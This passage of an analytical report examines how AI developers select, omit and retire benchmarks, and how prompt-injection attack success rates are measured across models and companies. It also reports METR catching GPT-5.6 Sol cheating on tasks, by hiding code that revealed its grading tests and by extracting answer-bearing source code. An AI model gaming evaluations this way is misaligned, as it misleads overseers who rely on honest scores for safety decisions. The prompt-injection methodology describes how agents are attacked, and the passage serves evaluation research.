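| All seven | 36 of 63 | 5 of 63 |

The gap is large, but it depends on which benchmarks Stanford HAI chose to list. A developer that measured bias thoroughly with its own test would get no mark for it. Stanford HAI accepts that developers test for safety internally, but says they rarely report results on shared benchmarks. Outsiders can therefore compare how well these models do mathematics far more easily than how readily they help with a crime.

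Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, avoided this problem by giving credit for any evaluation of a topic, whichever benchmark the developer used. They read 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 183 sources that appeared after release. Of the later sources, 152 came entirely from outsiders, 13 came from developers, and 18 came from developers who tested both their own models and other people's.

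The researchers looked for seven topics in each report: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of people who label data and moderate content. They scored a topic 0 if the report omitted it, 1 if the report contained only a vague statement that the developer had checked, 2 if it gave a result without much explanation, and 3 if it gave a result with enough detail to interpret it.

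Developers' own evaluations scored 0.72 on average, and outsiders' scored 2.62. Much of this difference probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside studies by topic, so a study of bias would nearly always include an evaluation of bias, whereas a developer's report got a 0 for every topic it left out. The averages therefore reflect how often developers leave a topic out more than who does better research. Developers' low average is still informative, because outsiders cannot supply some of the missing results. Outsiders can test a released model for bias, but only the developer knows how much electricity the training used or what it paid the people who labelled the data. Only 12% of developers' reports covered that labour at all.

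The average score for reporting on environmental costs fell from 2.25 for four models from the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for eleven models from the third quarter of 2025. Each quarter has a different mix of developers, so comparisons within one company are more reliable. Meta scored 3 on bias for its models up to Llama 2, in 2023, and 1 for Llama 4, in 2025. But it still scored 3 on environmental costs with Llama 4, so companies have not all reduced their reporting on the same topics.

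### What developers say about their silence

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who develop or run evaluations, five of them at companies. One company employee said evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said the company considered bias to a reasonable extent but played it down because of the political climate. Another said the environment had become a touchy subject, and that companies reported nothing because they did not want to look bad.

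On average, developers and outsiders covered sensitive content, such as hate speech, more consistently than any other topic. An academic interviewee said that companies worry about toxic output because they understand how it can damage their reputation, but that bias and unequal performance are less obvious to them. Reputation can thus be a reason to publish results showing that a company has dealt with a problem its customers already fear, or to stay silent about one they haven't thought about, since drawing attention to it may hurt the company.

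Other interviewees described practical obstacles. Some said that most of the seven topics had no good tests, and that designing one took a lot of time. One organisation had too few researchers. Another rented its computers, and the owner would not reveal even the postcode of the data centre, which the organisation needed to estimate the environmental effects of its electricity use. Ten interviewees are too few to show how common each reason is. Employees may also be readier to mention a lack of good tests than a bad result, though some did admit to hiding weaknesses.

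### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have a simple argument that companies should not be able to hide bad results for long. Suppose the quality of models is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each developer knows its own model's quality and can publish it at no cost, and customers can verify the number. Customers pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

If no developer publishes, customers expect each to have a quality of 0.5, so any developer above 0.5 gains by publishing. Once they do, customers know that the rest lie between 0 and 0.5 and expect 0.25 from them. Now every developer above 0.25 gains by publishing, which lowers expectations of the rest to 0.125, and so on. Eventually everyone publishes, except perhaps a developer with a quality of exactly 0, who gains nothing by it. Economists call this process unravelling.

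It stops early if publishing has a cost *c*, such as the work of running the test and writing it up. Let *t* be the quality at which a developer is indifferent. By publishing, it gets *t* − *c*. By staying silent, it gets the average quality of the silent developers, *t*/2. The two are equal when

*t* − *c* = *t*/2, that is, when *t* = 2*c*.

With a cost of 0.2, developers below 0.4 stay silent, which is 40% of them. The process takes several rounds to get there:

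| Round | What customers expect of a silent developer | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Above 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.35 | Above 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.275 | Above 0.475 |
| Eventually | 0.20 | Above 0.40 |

At a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody publishes, because even a perfect model would not earn the cost back.

Developers also stay silent more often when customers care less about the property. If customers would pay half as much for each improvement, a developer gets *t*/2 − *c* by publishing and *t*/4 by staying silent, so *t* = 4*c*. With a cost of 0.2, 80% of developers stay silent. This fits the employee's comment that evaluations have to support product adoption. Presumably, few customers choose a chatbot for its carbon emissions, so even a developer with low emissions gains little by publishing them.

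Customers may care less about public scores than developers' announcements suggest. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks, or decided against using them, in research, policy or product development. All three groups used benchmarks to compare models, but those in policy and product development rarely thought a score was enough for an important decision, and many were building their own tests. One participant who worked on safety features said public benchmarks did not suit him because his company had its own definition of safety.

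The participants were also more likely to reject a model for a low score than to accept it for a high one. If customers behave the same way, a developer with a middling safety result has more to lose by publishing it than the simple model implies. The interviews, held in September 2024, mostly concerned tests people had run on their own systems, so they are only indirect evidence of how customers read announcements.

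### Why a choice of metrics weakens the inference

Customers can treat silence as bad news only if they know that the developer has a result to hide. Suppose 100 developers could each publish the result of a safety test for free, but 25 have not run it, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their models, which would score a half on average. Of the 75 that have run it, the 25 that scored below a third stay silent, and their average score is a sixth. Customers cannot tell the two silent groups apart, so they expect any silent developer to score a third, the average across both groups. A developer that scored less than that is therefore better off staying silent.

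The problem grows with the number of metrics, because nobody runs or publishes all of them. Suppose each developer has run ten tests, its scores are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1, and its announcement has room for three. If it picks its best three, they will average about 0.82, although all ten average 0.5. Two developers of equal quality can publish different sets of three and each look excellent. A careful reader who knows this should expect a score of about 0.36 on each missing test, which is below average but not terrible. If the developer were free to publish all ten and readers knew it had run them, they would again suspect that any missing score was bad.

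The empty cells in Stanford HAI's table are hard to interpret. When six of seven developers leave out a benchmark, readers can infer little about any one of them from the missing result. Leaving out a popular capability benchmark is more suspicious, although more than half of the announcements that Baack and colleagues examined left out even AIME 2025. If all developers agreed on a few safety benchmarks, or a regulator named them, missing results would be easier to interpret. Only developers with good results would benefit from such an agreement, and a developer may not know in advance whether its results will be good.

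There is little sign of unravelling, in which silence becomes steadily more damaging and companies therefore keep disclosing more. Stanford HAI reports that developers' average score on a transparency index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

### Who can retire a benchmark

Developers influence comparisons by choosing benchmarks and also by abandoning them. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified, and in July it withdrew support for SWE-bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement.

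Both benchmarks give a model problems from real software projects and use short programs, called unit tests, to check its solutions. OpenAI created the Verified version in 2024 because many problems in the original SWE-bench were unclear or had faulty tests. It had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers for each, and kept 500.

Some tests in SWE-bench Verified were still faulty. OpenAI later audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, choosing ones that its o3 model did not consistently solve. The company's *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), the Chinese version of the February announcement, reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. This is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem would score about 84%, unless it happened to write its solutions in the form that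 the faulty tests required or had seen the answers before.

OpenAI found that the leading models it tested could reproduce original fixes written by human programmers, suggesting that the fixes were in their training data. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and any further rise might have come partly from memorized fixes.

However, the audit covered only problems that a model had failed, so OpenAI could find tests that were too strict but was unlikely to find tests that were too lenient. The 59.4% figure therefore doesn't apply to the other 362 problems. OpenAI also used its own model to select the problems, and another company's model might have failed different ones.

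In July OpenAI reported similar trouble with SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had built. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The software vendor Hyrax, in its commentary *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), puts the number of public tasks in the audit at 731, so about 220 would be faulty. Hyrax adds that the faults distorted successes as well as failures.

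OpenAI had good reasons to correct the record. It explained its decisions in a way that others could check, and in July it had to admit that its own advice had been wrong. According to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, it asked the wider evaluation community to develop new benchmarks rather than offering one of its own. Accurate tests also matter for safety, because OpenAI uses capability measurements when deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. A test that rejects correct solutions could make a model look weaker than it is.

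Another interpretation of the withdrawals is that OpenAI was choosing how customers compare it with its rivals. By February the leading models all scored around 80% on SWE-bench Verified, so no company could stand out. On SWE-bench Pro the gaps were wider, and an OpenAI model came first. The blog devtake listed GPT-5.4 at 59.1%, Meta's Muse Spark at 55.0% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 51.9%. OpenAI presumably knew how its models performed on Pro before it recommended the test. It later withdrew its support in the same week that it released GPT-5.6 Sol.

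The two readings are compatible, since a company can find real faults and still choose when to look for them. The February decision fits both. The July decision favours the first reading if OpenAI still expected to lead on SWE-bench Pro, because it would have been giving up a flattering comparison. Several years of audits would give better evidence. If a company examined the benchmarks it led as often as those where it trailed, it would be hard to accuse it of choosing benchmarks in its own favour.

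OpenAI can't retire a benchmark alone, even one it created, because anyone with the tasks can keep running them. Outsiders had already begun to use SWE-bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the center's staff reproduced OpenAI's published numbers for GPT-5.4 before testing other models. But a large developer can make a benchmark much less useful by leaving it out of its announcements, because others can then no longer compare results with that developer's models.

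Critics who don't sell models seem to have less influence. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and found published evidence against the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. Developers went on to cite the benchmark more often than before. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of its mentions in the year's announcements came after the review, compared with the little under half expected if developers had mentioned it equally often all year.

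The criticism may still have had an effect, because a new benchmark usually spreads during its first year and this one might otherwise have spread faster. The fault was also smaller overall than the one in SWE-bench Pro, since biology, medicine and chemistry make up only about 18% of the questions. Developers could reasonably have continued to use the rest, but the total score that some companies kept citing depended partly on the disputed answers.

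### Marketing and other explanations

Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks largely to tell a story of progress. The changing labels for LiveCodeBench support this, as do the interviews about bias and the environment. If selling models were the main reason for leaving out unwelcome topics, however, developers with nothing to sell should report much more. Reuel and colleagues' data allow a rough test:

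| Developer | Models | Average score, all seven topics | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 155 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Non-profits | 12 | 0.56 | 1.33 |
| Universities | 8 | 0.77 | 1.50 |
| Government-backed organisations | 11 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

Non-profits reported no more than companies overall, so commercial interest can't be the only reason for sparse reporting. But universities and non-profits reported much more than companies on environmental impact, the topic a company employee called touchy. These groups are small and include organisations that value openness for its own sake, but the pattern suggests that marketing explains the lack of reporting on some topics better than on others.

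When most models score near the maximum on an old test, developers have a good reason to drop it. This saturation helps explain why 71.9% of the benchmarks in 2025 announcements were no more than about three years old. It explains the lack of safety results less well. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned good grades on the AILuminate safety benchmark under ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when people tried to trick it. Developers could still learn and show a good deal by publishing how their models score under such attacks.

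Cost matters most for small organisations, and for topics such as labour conditions that have no standard test. It is a weaker excuse for a large company that already runs many evaluations for each release. Differences between products explain part of the variety that Baack and colleagues found, since coding tests don't apply to image generators. But when Stanford HAI compared general-purpose models, most of its responsible-AI table was still empty.

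Some results may be missing at a model's release because the evaluations take time to finish. Reuel and colleagues found that 13% of developers' own evaluations appeared after release, and that these tended to be more thorough. OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5, for example, came out a year and a half after the model. A company that delayed bad results on purpose would have little reason to report them in more detail. Whatever the cause, the delay is a problem for users, because many will have chosen a model by the time the results appear.

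Some tests can't be published safely in full. The questions in a test of knowledge about biological weapons might help someone build one, and developers may accidentally or deliberately train future models on any test that appears online. These are good reasons to keep the questions secret, but not always the score. A developer could publish the score alone, but readers could not verify it, and a developer with a worse model could claim the same number. The unravelling argument then fails at its first step. An outside evaluator with confidential access to the test and the model could restore some trust, provided the developer did not choose which of the evaluator's results to publish.

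## Prompt injection and the attack success rate

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Several developers publish test results in their system cards, mostly as an attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals that attackers achieved. Readers can rarely compare two companies' rates, because the companies test different things in different ways.

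### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that a success rate is an estimate of some exact quantity, which researchers often leave undefined. Their examples come from jailbreaking, where the user is the attacker, but the argument applies equally to prompt injection. Four choices fix the quantity:

- the goals, meaning the range of harmful results that attackers might want
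- the conditions, such as the system's settings and what the attacker knows
- the success criteria, which define what counts as a successful attack
- the way of combining several attempts at one goal into a single verdict

A judge, which can be a person or a program, applies the success criteria to decide whether each attack worked, and it can make mistakes. Two attack success rates are comparable only if the tests measure comparable quantities and measure them accurately. Medical researchers would not compare three-year survival on an old drug with two-year survival on a new one, but Chouldechova and colleagues found AI researchers making similar comparisons.

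In one published comparison, a new jailbreaking method scored 0.89 against Llama 2 13B, an older Meta chat model, and an established method scored 0.31. For the established method, the researchers took a single response to each harmful request. For the new one, they took eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, had a program pick the most promising one, and asked the judge about that. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

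1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With *p* at 0.01 and *K* at 392, the probability that at least one of the *K* independent attempts succeeds is 0.98. A method that works once in a hundred tries would appear to succeed almost every time.

When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, the success rate for single responses stayed at about 0.2 under nearly all settings, but the rate for the best of 49 responses rose as they made the model's answers more random. The new method seems to have scored high mainly because of randomness and the number of attempts. They also put 160 requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, without any jailbreak, and the judge counted at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaking methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

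Those 160 requests also show how a poor choice of goals can distort an attack success rate. The earlier study counted "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" as harmful. Of its ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy. A model that answers the other nine gets a worse score without being clearly less safe.

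### When the judge makes mistakes

Let *a* be the true success rate. A judge recognises some share of the real successes, the true positive rate (TPR), and wrongly counts some share of the failures as successes, the false positive rate (FPR). On average, the test will report

TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

Suppose that the true attack success rate is 50% for each of two systems, and that the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, so the reported rate is 0.46. On the second, it has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, so the reported rate is 0.60. The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different errors on it. This can happen in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often misclassified a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely did so with other models.

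False positives matter more in tests of prompt injection, where true success rates are often low. If attacks succeed 1% of the time, a judge that catches every success but also counts 2% of failures as successes will report a rate of about 3%. The errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If no attack ever worked, but the judge had an independent 0.5% chance of counting each failure as a success, an attacker with 100 attempts per target would appear to break 39% of the targets.

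Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge whether browser attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded. Anthropic said this judge missed almost no successes but might count some failures as successes, so the published rate was more likely to be too high than too low. For the later Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used a program inside each test environment to check whether the attack had worked.

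### One attempt and a hundred attempts

The security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming (ART). It collected attacks from a public arena where thousands of experts tried to break leading models, and kept those that worked on several models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers beat Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The formula for repeated attempts predicts much higher rates if every target is equally vulnerable:

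| Attempts | Reported | All targets equally vulnerable | 37% of targets immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

In the last column's model, attacks never succeed against 37% of targets and succeed on 7.5% of attempts against each of the others. This model fits the reported figures closely, so the targets probably differed greatly in vulnerability. The fit doesn't prove that any target was immune. A target that could be compromised once in 10,000 attempts would look immune after a hundred, but a patient attacker would have a good chance of succeeding eventually.

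Because of this unevenness, the rate for one attempt is a poor guide to the rate for many, and models can even change places. Gray Swan also ran ART for Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 2026, using only attacks hidden in material the agent reads:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 6.7% | 31.8% | 66.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 1.2% | 9.4% | 32.5% |
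| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 1.0% | 9.4% | 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.2% | 2.2% | 21.7% |

Gemini did slightly better than GPT-5.4 when the attacker had one attempt, the same with ten, and clearly worse with a hundred. Gemini's failures were presumably spread over more targets than GPT-5.4's.

The relevant column depends on the attacker. A criminal who plants one malicious web page may get a single attempt at each of many agents. If 100,000 agents read the page and each has a 0.2% chance of following its instructions, about 200 will follow them. A spy who wants one company's files may try many times, so the last column is more relevant. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target works, and that repeated attempts make them easier to catch, so its own tests are harsher than most real attacks.

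Meta argued that the one-attempt rate best represented Muse Spark's situation at launch because outsiders could not access the model directly through an API. This is debatable, since anyone could use the Meta AI assistant, which ran on Muse Spark, and an attacker might learn from its responses.

Journalists can easily lose track of such conditions. VentureBeat presented the 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% for Opus 4.5 as results from coding environments. Anthropic's coding test used a different attacker, and its rate for one attempt was 0.3% or 0.7%, depending on whether the model reasoned at length before acting. Anthropic also published two versions of the ART results, one for hidden instructions alone and one that added jailbreaks and other direct attacks by users. The Decoder did not specify which version its figures came from, so comparing them with those in Meta's report would be risky.

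### What four companies published in spring 2026

VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in late May, and concluded that no two matched. The table uses VentureBeat's account for OpenAI and Google, and the companies' own documents for most of the rest.

| Company and model | Where it tested the agent | Attacker | Attempts per target | Result before extra safeguards |
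|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Tool use, coding, computer use, browser | Mostly adaptive | 1 to 200 | 7.0% of attempts succeeded in coding, 31.5% in the browser |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Connectors | Known attacks | One score only | Robustness of 0.963 |
| Google, Gemini 3 | Nothing published | None | None | No figure |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Tool use, web search | Adaptive and fixed | 1 to 100 | 6.7% to 77.3% with one attempt |

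An adaptive attacker changes its approach in response to what the model does. "Computer use" means operating a computer through its screen, as a person would. Connectors link a model to outside services.

Unlike an attack success rate, OpenAI's score is better when it is higher. It fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, the attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, or about 18 times, which sounds far more alarming than the fall in the score. Because OpenAI used attacks it already knew, the score shows little about how the model would handle new ones. Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant than before, but published no number to support this.

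VentureBeat wrongly reported that Meta had published no card for a closed model, and it cited results for separate protective software instead. Meta had published its report on Muse Spark in April, with results from four tests of prompt injection. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark of everyday tasks such as banking and booking travel, attackers succeeded 11.7% of the time with one attempt and 33.2% with five. In Meta's own test of web research, the one-attempt rates were 22.2% for simple attacks and 77.3% for complex ones. VentureBeat was therefore also wrong to say that Anthropic had published the spring's highest figures.

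Even a single test of one model can produce very different rates. In the browser test, attackers had ten attempts in each of 129 environments. Anthropic later gave these results for Opus 4.8:

| What Anthropic counted | With extended thinking | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 31.5% | 17.8% |
| Environments with at least one success | 62.8% | 46.5% |
| Successful attempts with the strongest safeguards | 0.08% | 0.08% |

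With extended thinking, the model reasons at length before it acts. Attackers broke into 63% of the environments but failed more than 99.9% of the time, so a critic and a salesperson could each truthfully cite a figure that suits their case. A business that uses Anthropic's browser product needs the figure with that product's safeguards, while one that builds its own agent on the bare model needs the first two rows.

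### The July system cards

In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported large improvements over Opus 4.8. With extended thinking and no extra safeguards, the share of successful attempts fell as follows:

| | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Scenarios broken, Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Computer use | 7.14% | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 31.5% | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |

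The last column supports the earlier point that vulnerability is uneven. In computer use, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. In coding, if the 0.56% success rate had applied equally to every scenario, 200 attempts at each would have broken about 27 of the 40, but attackers broke 13. These counts are imprecise because there are so few scenarios. Even if the 14 computer-use scenarios were a random sample of real tasks, one broken scenario would be compatible with a true share of vulnerable tasks anywhere from under 1% to about a third.

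The coding result may also exaggerate the improvement. Gray Swan's automated attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models before attacking Opus 5. If those models included Opus 4.8, the attacker had trained against Opus 4.8 but not against Opus 5.

With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, no attack in the browser test succeeded against Opus 5, which prompted The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The safeguards made a large difference, but the test is too limited to support that title. Zero successes in 129 environments is still compatible with attackers breaking almost 3% of similar environments, and they had only ten attempts in each. The same safeguards had already reduced the attack success rate to zero for two other Claude models, so the result is only partly due to Opus 5 itself.

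Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), also from July, shows an even larger improvement for the new version of its model. With one attempt, the success rate fell from 11.9% to 0.7% on AgentDojo and from 6.1% to 0.3% on ART. In the same comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.5% and 0.1%, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.2% and 0.8%. Meta's April report gave 11.7% and 6.7% for the old version, so repeating a test can change a rate by about half a percentage point, roughly as much as some of the gaps between the best models.

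Comparisons across several generations are harder because the tests change. Anthropic reported a browser attack success rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 without safeguards, and 31.5% for the later Opus 4.8, but these two rates can't establish whether the models became more vulnerable. The earlier test gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment, counted only the attacks that the model encountered, and used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. The later one gave attackers ten attempts, made sure the model always saw the attack, and used a program as the judge.

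Computer use shows the same difficulty. With extended thinking, Opus 4.5 resisted every attack, even when the attacker had 200 attempts. Anthropic concluded that the test had become too easy and promised stronger attackers. For the next version, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported success rates of 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% within 200. The rates may have risen because the new model was worse or because the attacker was better. Testing Opus 4.5 again with the attacker used for Opus 4.6 would have separated these explanations.

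### Who ran the comparisons

A company that tests its rivals' models can favour its own through its choice of attacks, settings or number of attempts, so it matters who ran each comparison.

| Test | Published by | Who ran it | Most resistant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART, for Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Gray Swan | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| ART, April 2026 | Meta | Gray Swan | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| AgentDojo and web research, April 2026 | Meta | Meta, with some attacks from the firm Trajectory Labs | Claude Opus 4.6 |
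| Indirect Prompt Injection, July 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic for its own models, not stated for others | Claude Opus 5 |

Gray Swan built the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, with government institutes in Britain and the United States and several developers. Anthropic reported that attackers with up to 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, against Meta's Muse Spark in 16.5% and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. With a single attempt, the rates for Opus 5 and Sol were 0.2% and 3.1%. Sol's rate was therefore about 15 times Opus 5's with a single attempt but ten times with up to 15 attempts, so the size of Anthropic's lead depends on the number of attempts.

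Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the other companies' public models may have had some, which would have given them an advantage. Anthropic also warned readers not to compare Gemini 3.1 Pro with the other models, because participants in the contest that supplied the attacks had targeted it directly, making the test unusually hard for it.

The strongest evidence for Claude's lead comes from Meta, which had no reason to make a competitor look good. Gray Swan depends less on any one result than the developers do, but it works with both Anthropic and Meta and may want to stay on good terms with them. Still, it ranked Meta's model last in a report that Meta then published.

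### Why companies publish bad numbers

Three of the four companies published unflattering results, so the simplest version of the interest explanation, that companies publish only flattering measures, is wrong for them. Anthropic published the 31.5% and, as VentureBeat reports, disclosed that Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor in coding. OpenAI published a score that had fallen, and Meta published four tests in which its own model came last or second to last.

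Self-interest can still explain much of what Anthropic did. Its models came first in every comparison in the table, so it gains when customers pay attention to prompt injection. The 31.5% also improved on the 50.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same test, and it appeared beside a rate of 0.5% with the safeguards of the time. A reader could take the contrast as an advertisement for the safeguards. Reporting the coding regression had no such advantage, and a company that cared only about its next sale would probably have left it out.

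Wanting a reputation for candour would better explain the decision to publish the regression. Customers are more likely to believe a company's good results if it also publishes bad ones. Meta gave a similar reason for its safety reports in an announcement, promising to share "where our evaluations fell short".

Meta risked fairly little by publishing poor results in April, however, because most of its agent tests assumed that the model could use tools that Meta AI did not yet offer. For that reason, Meta described the tests as a "forward-looking baseline, not an assessment of today's system". The exception was web search, which Meta AI already offered, so the poor result Meta published for it affected current users. By the time Meta sold the model to developers in July, the attack success rates for AgentDojo and ART had fallen below 1%.

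The July report had no section on the web research test that had produced the 77.3% result. Meta added a different test, SWE-PI, which may have suited its new customers better. Meta could also have dropped the older test because the results were still bad. Publishing a poor result for a product it was already selling to developers would be better evidence of candour than the April report.

Business customers probably also influence what companies report. Anthropic sells agents that write code and operate browsers, and a buyer's security staff will want to know how often attackers can take control of these agents. This helps explain why Anthropic reports each use separately, and why Meta paid more attention to developers' uses once it had an API to sell. But OpenAI and Google also sell agents to businesses, and published much less. Differences between products can't explain this gap either,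 because OpenAI's coding agent faces the same kind of attack as Anthropic's.

A developer can't hide a bad result by staying silent if rivals and outside firms can run the same test. Google published no attack success rate for Gemini 3, but Meta reported that attackers with 100 attempts beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on 45.5% of ART's targets. OpenAI published a single score for connectors, but Anthropic published a rate of 20.8% for GPT-5.5 on the newer benchmark. A company that expects others to release such figures has less to lose by publishing them first, with its own explanation.

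The companies have not yet settled on one test. In July, Meta still reported ART, but Anthropic had retired it because Claude models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. That was fair for results on one attempt, but Gray Swan had found in the spring that attackers given 100 attempts still beat Opus 4.6 on 21.7% of targets. The test could therefore still reveal weaknesses in at least one recent Claude model. Anthropic's replacement includes more varied and realistic tasks but stops at 15 attempts, so customers who worry about persistent attackers no longer get the 100-attempt results, which were the most relevant to them.

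## Metrics that decide when a model counts as dangerous

Some metrics oblige a developer to act when a model reaches a certain result. A high attack success rate creates no such obligation, though it may drive customers away. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are company policies that list dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or automating AI research. Each company commits to extra safeguards once a model has one of these capabilities to a given degree.

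A developer normally wants high capability scores because they attract customers. But if a score above some level means a delayed release or expensive safeguards, the developer gains from scoring just below that level. In Tetenov's model of drug approval, the regulator sets the threshold and the company responds to it, whereas an AI developer usually sets the threshold, chooses the test and reports the result itself.

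### How METR measures time horizons

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, developed the time horizon, the best-known measure of how much work a model can do by itself. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate. It is not the time the model spends working (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR calculates it in four steps.

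1. It collects tasks, mainly in software, and times skilled people doing them. Understanding AI gives the example of speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, which took human programmers about eight hours.
2. It has the model attempt every task and records whether it succeeds.
3. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near 100% to near 0% as tasks get longer. Task length is on a logarithmic scale, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from four to eight.
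4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, or sometimes 80%.

The common scale lets METR compare models that no single test could cover. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR originally combined three sets of tasks. The easiest took a person between one and 30 seconds, while the hardest included research problems on which most experts could make some progress in eight hours. By this measure, GPT-2 could do tasks that take a person about two seconds, and GPT-5 could do tasks that take about three hours.

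The success rate matters a great deal. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the time a person needs for a task, the curve gives

odds of success = (*h*/*t*)^*k*,

where *k* describes how steeply success falls with length. In December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR put the model's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. Those two figures imply a *k* of about 0.58, which determines the rest of the curve:

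| Success rate | Task length for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | About 7 minutes |
| 99% | About 7 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and the curve may not hold that far out. Still, they show why a "five-hour" model can't replace an employee for five hours. Opus 4.5 set a record at a 50% success rate, but at 80% it did only about as well as older models, so whether it was an advance depends on the rate used. A developer who can easily check the output and let the model try again might reasonably use 50%. One who wanted to leave a model in charge of an expensive training run would need a much higher rate, and someone worried about an attacker with unlimited attempts would want a rate below 50%.

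### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

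| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the work as instructed, which is what an employer would want to know. Counting it as success measures how often the model gets a passing result by any means. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating would estimate what the model can do without cheating, but only if the tasks on which it cheated were no harder than other tasks of the same length. Excluding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

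METR normally counts cheating as failure. It had this rule before it tested Sol, so it can't have chosen the rule to suit Sol's result. But the rule is awkward when a time horizon serves as a warning of danger, because a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly gets a lower score. A developer that wanted its model to stay below a threshold would benefit from the cheating even without intending it.

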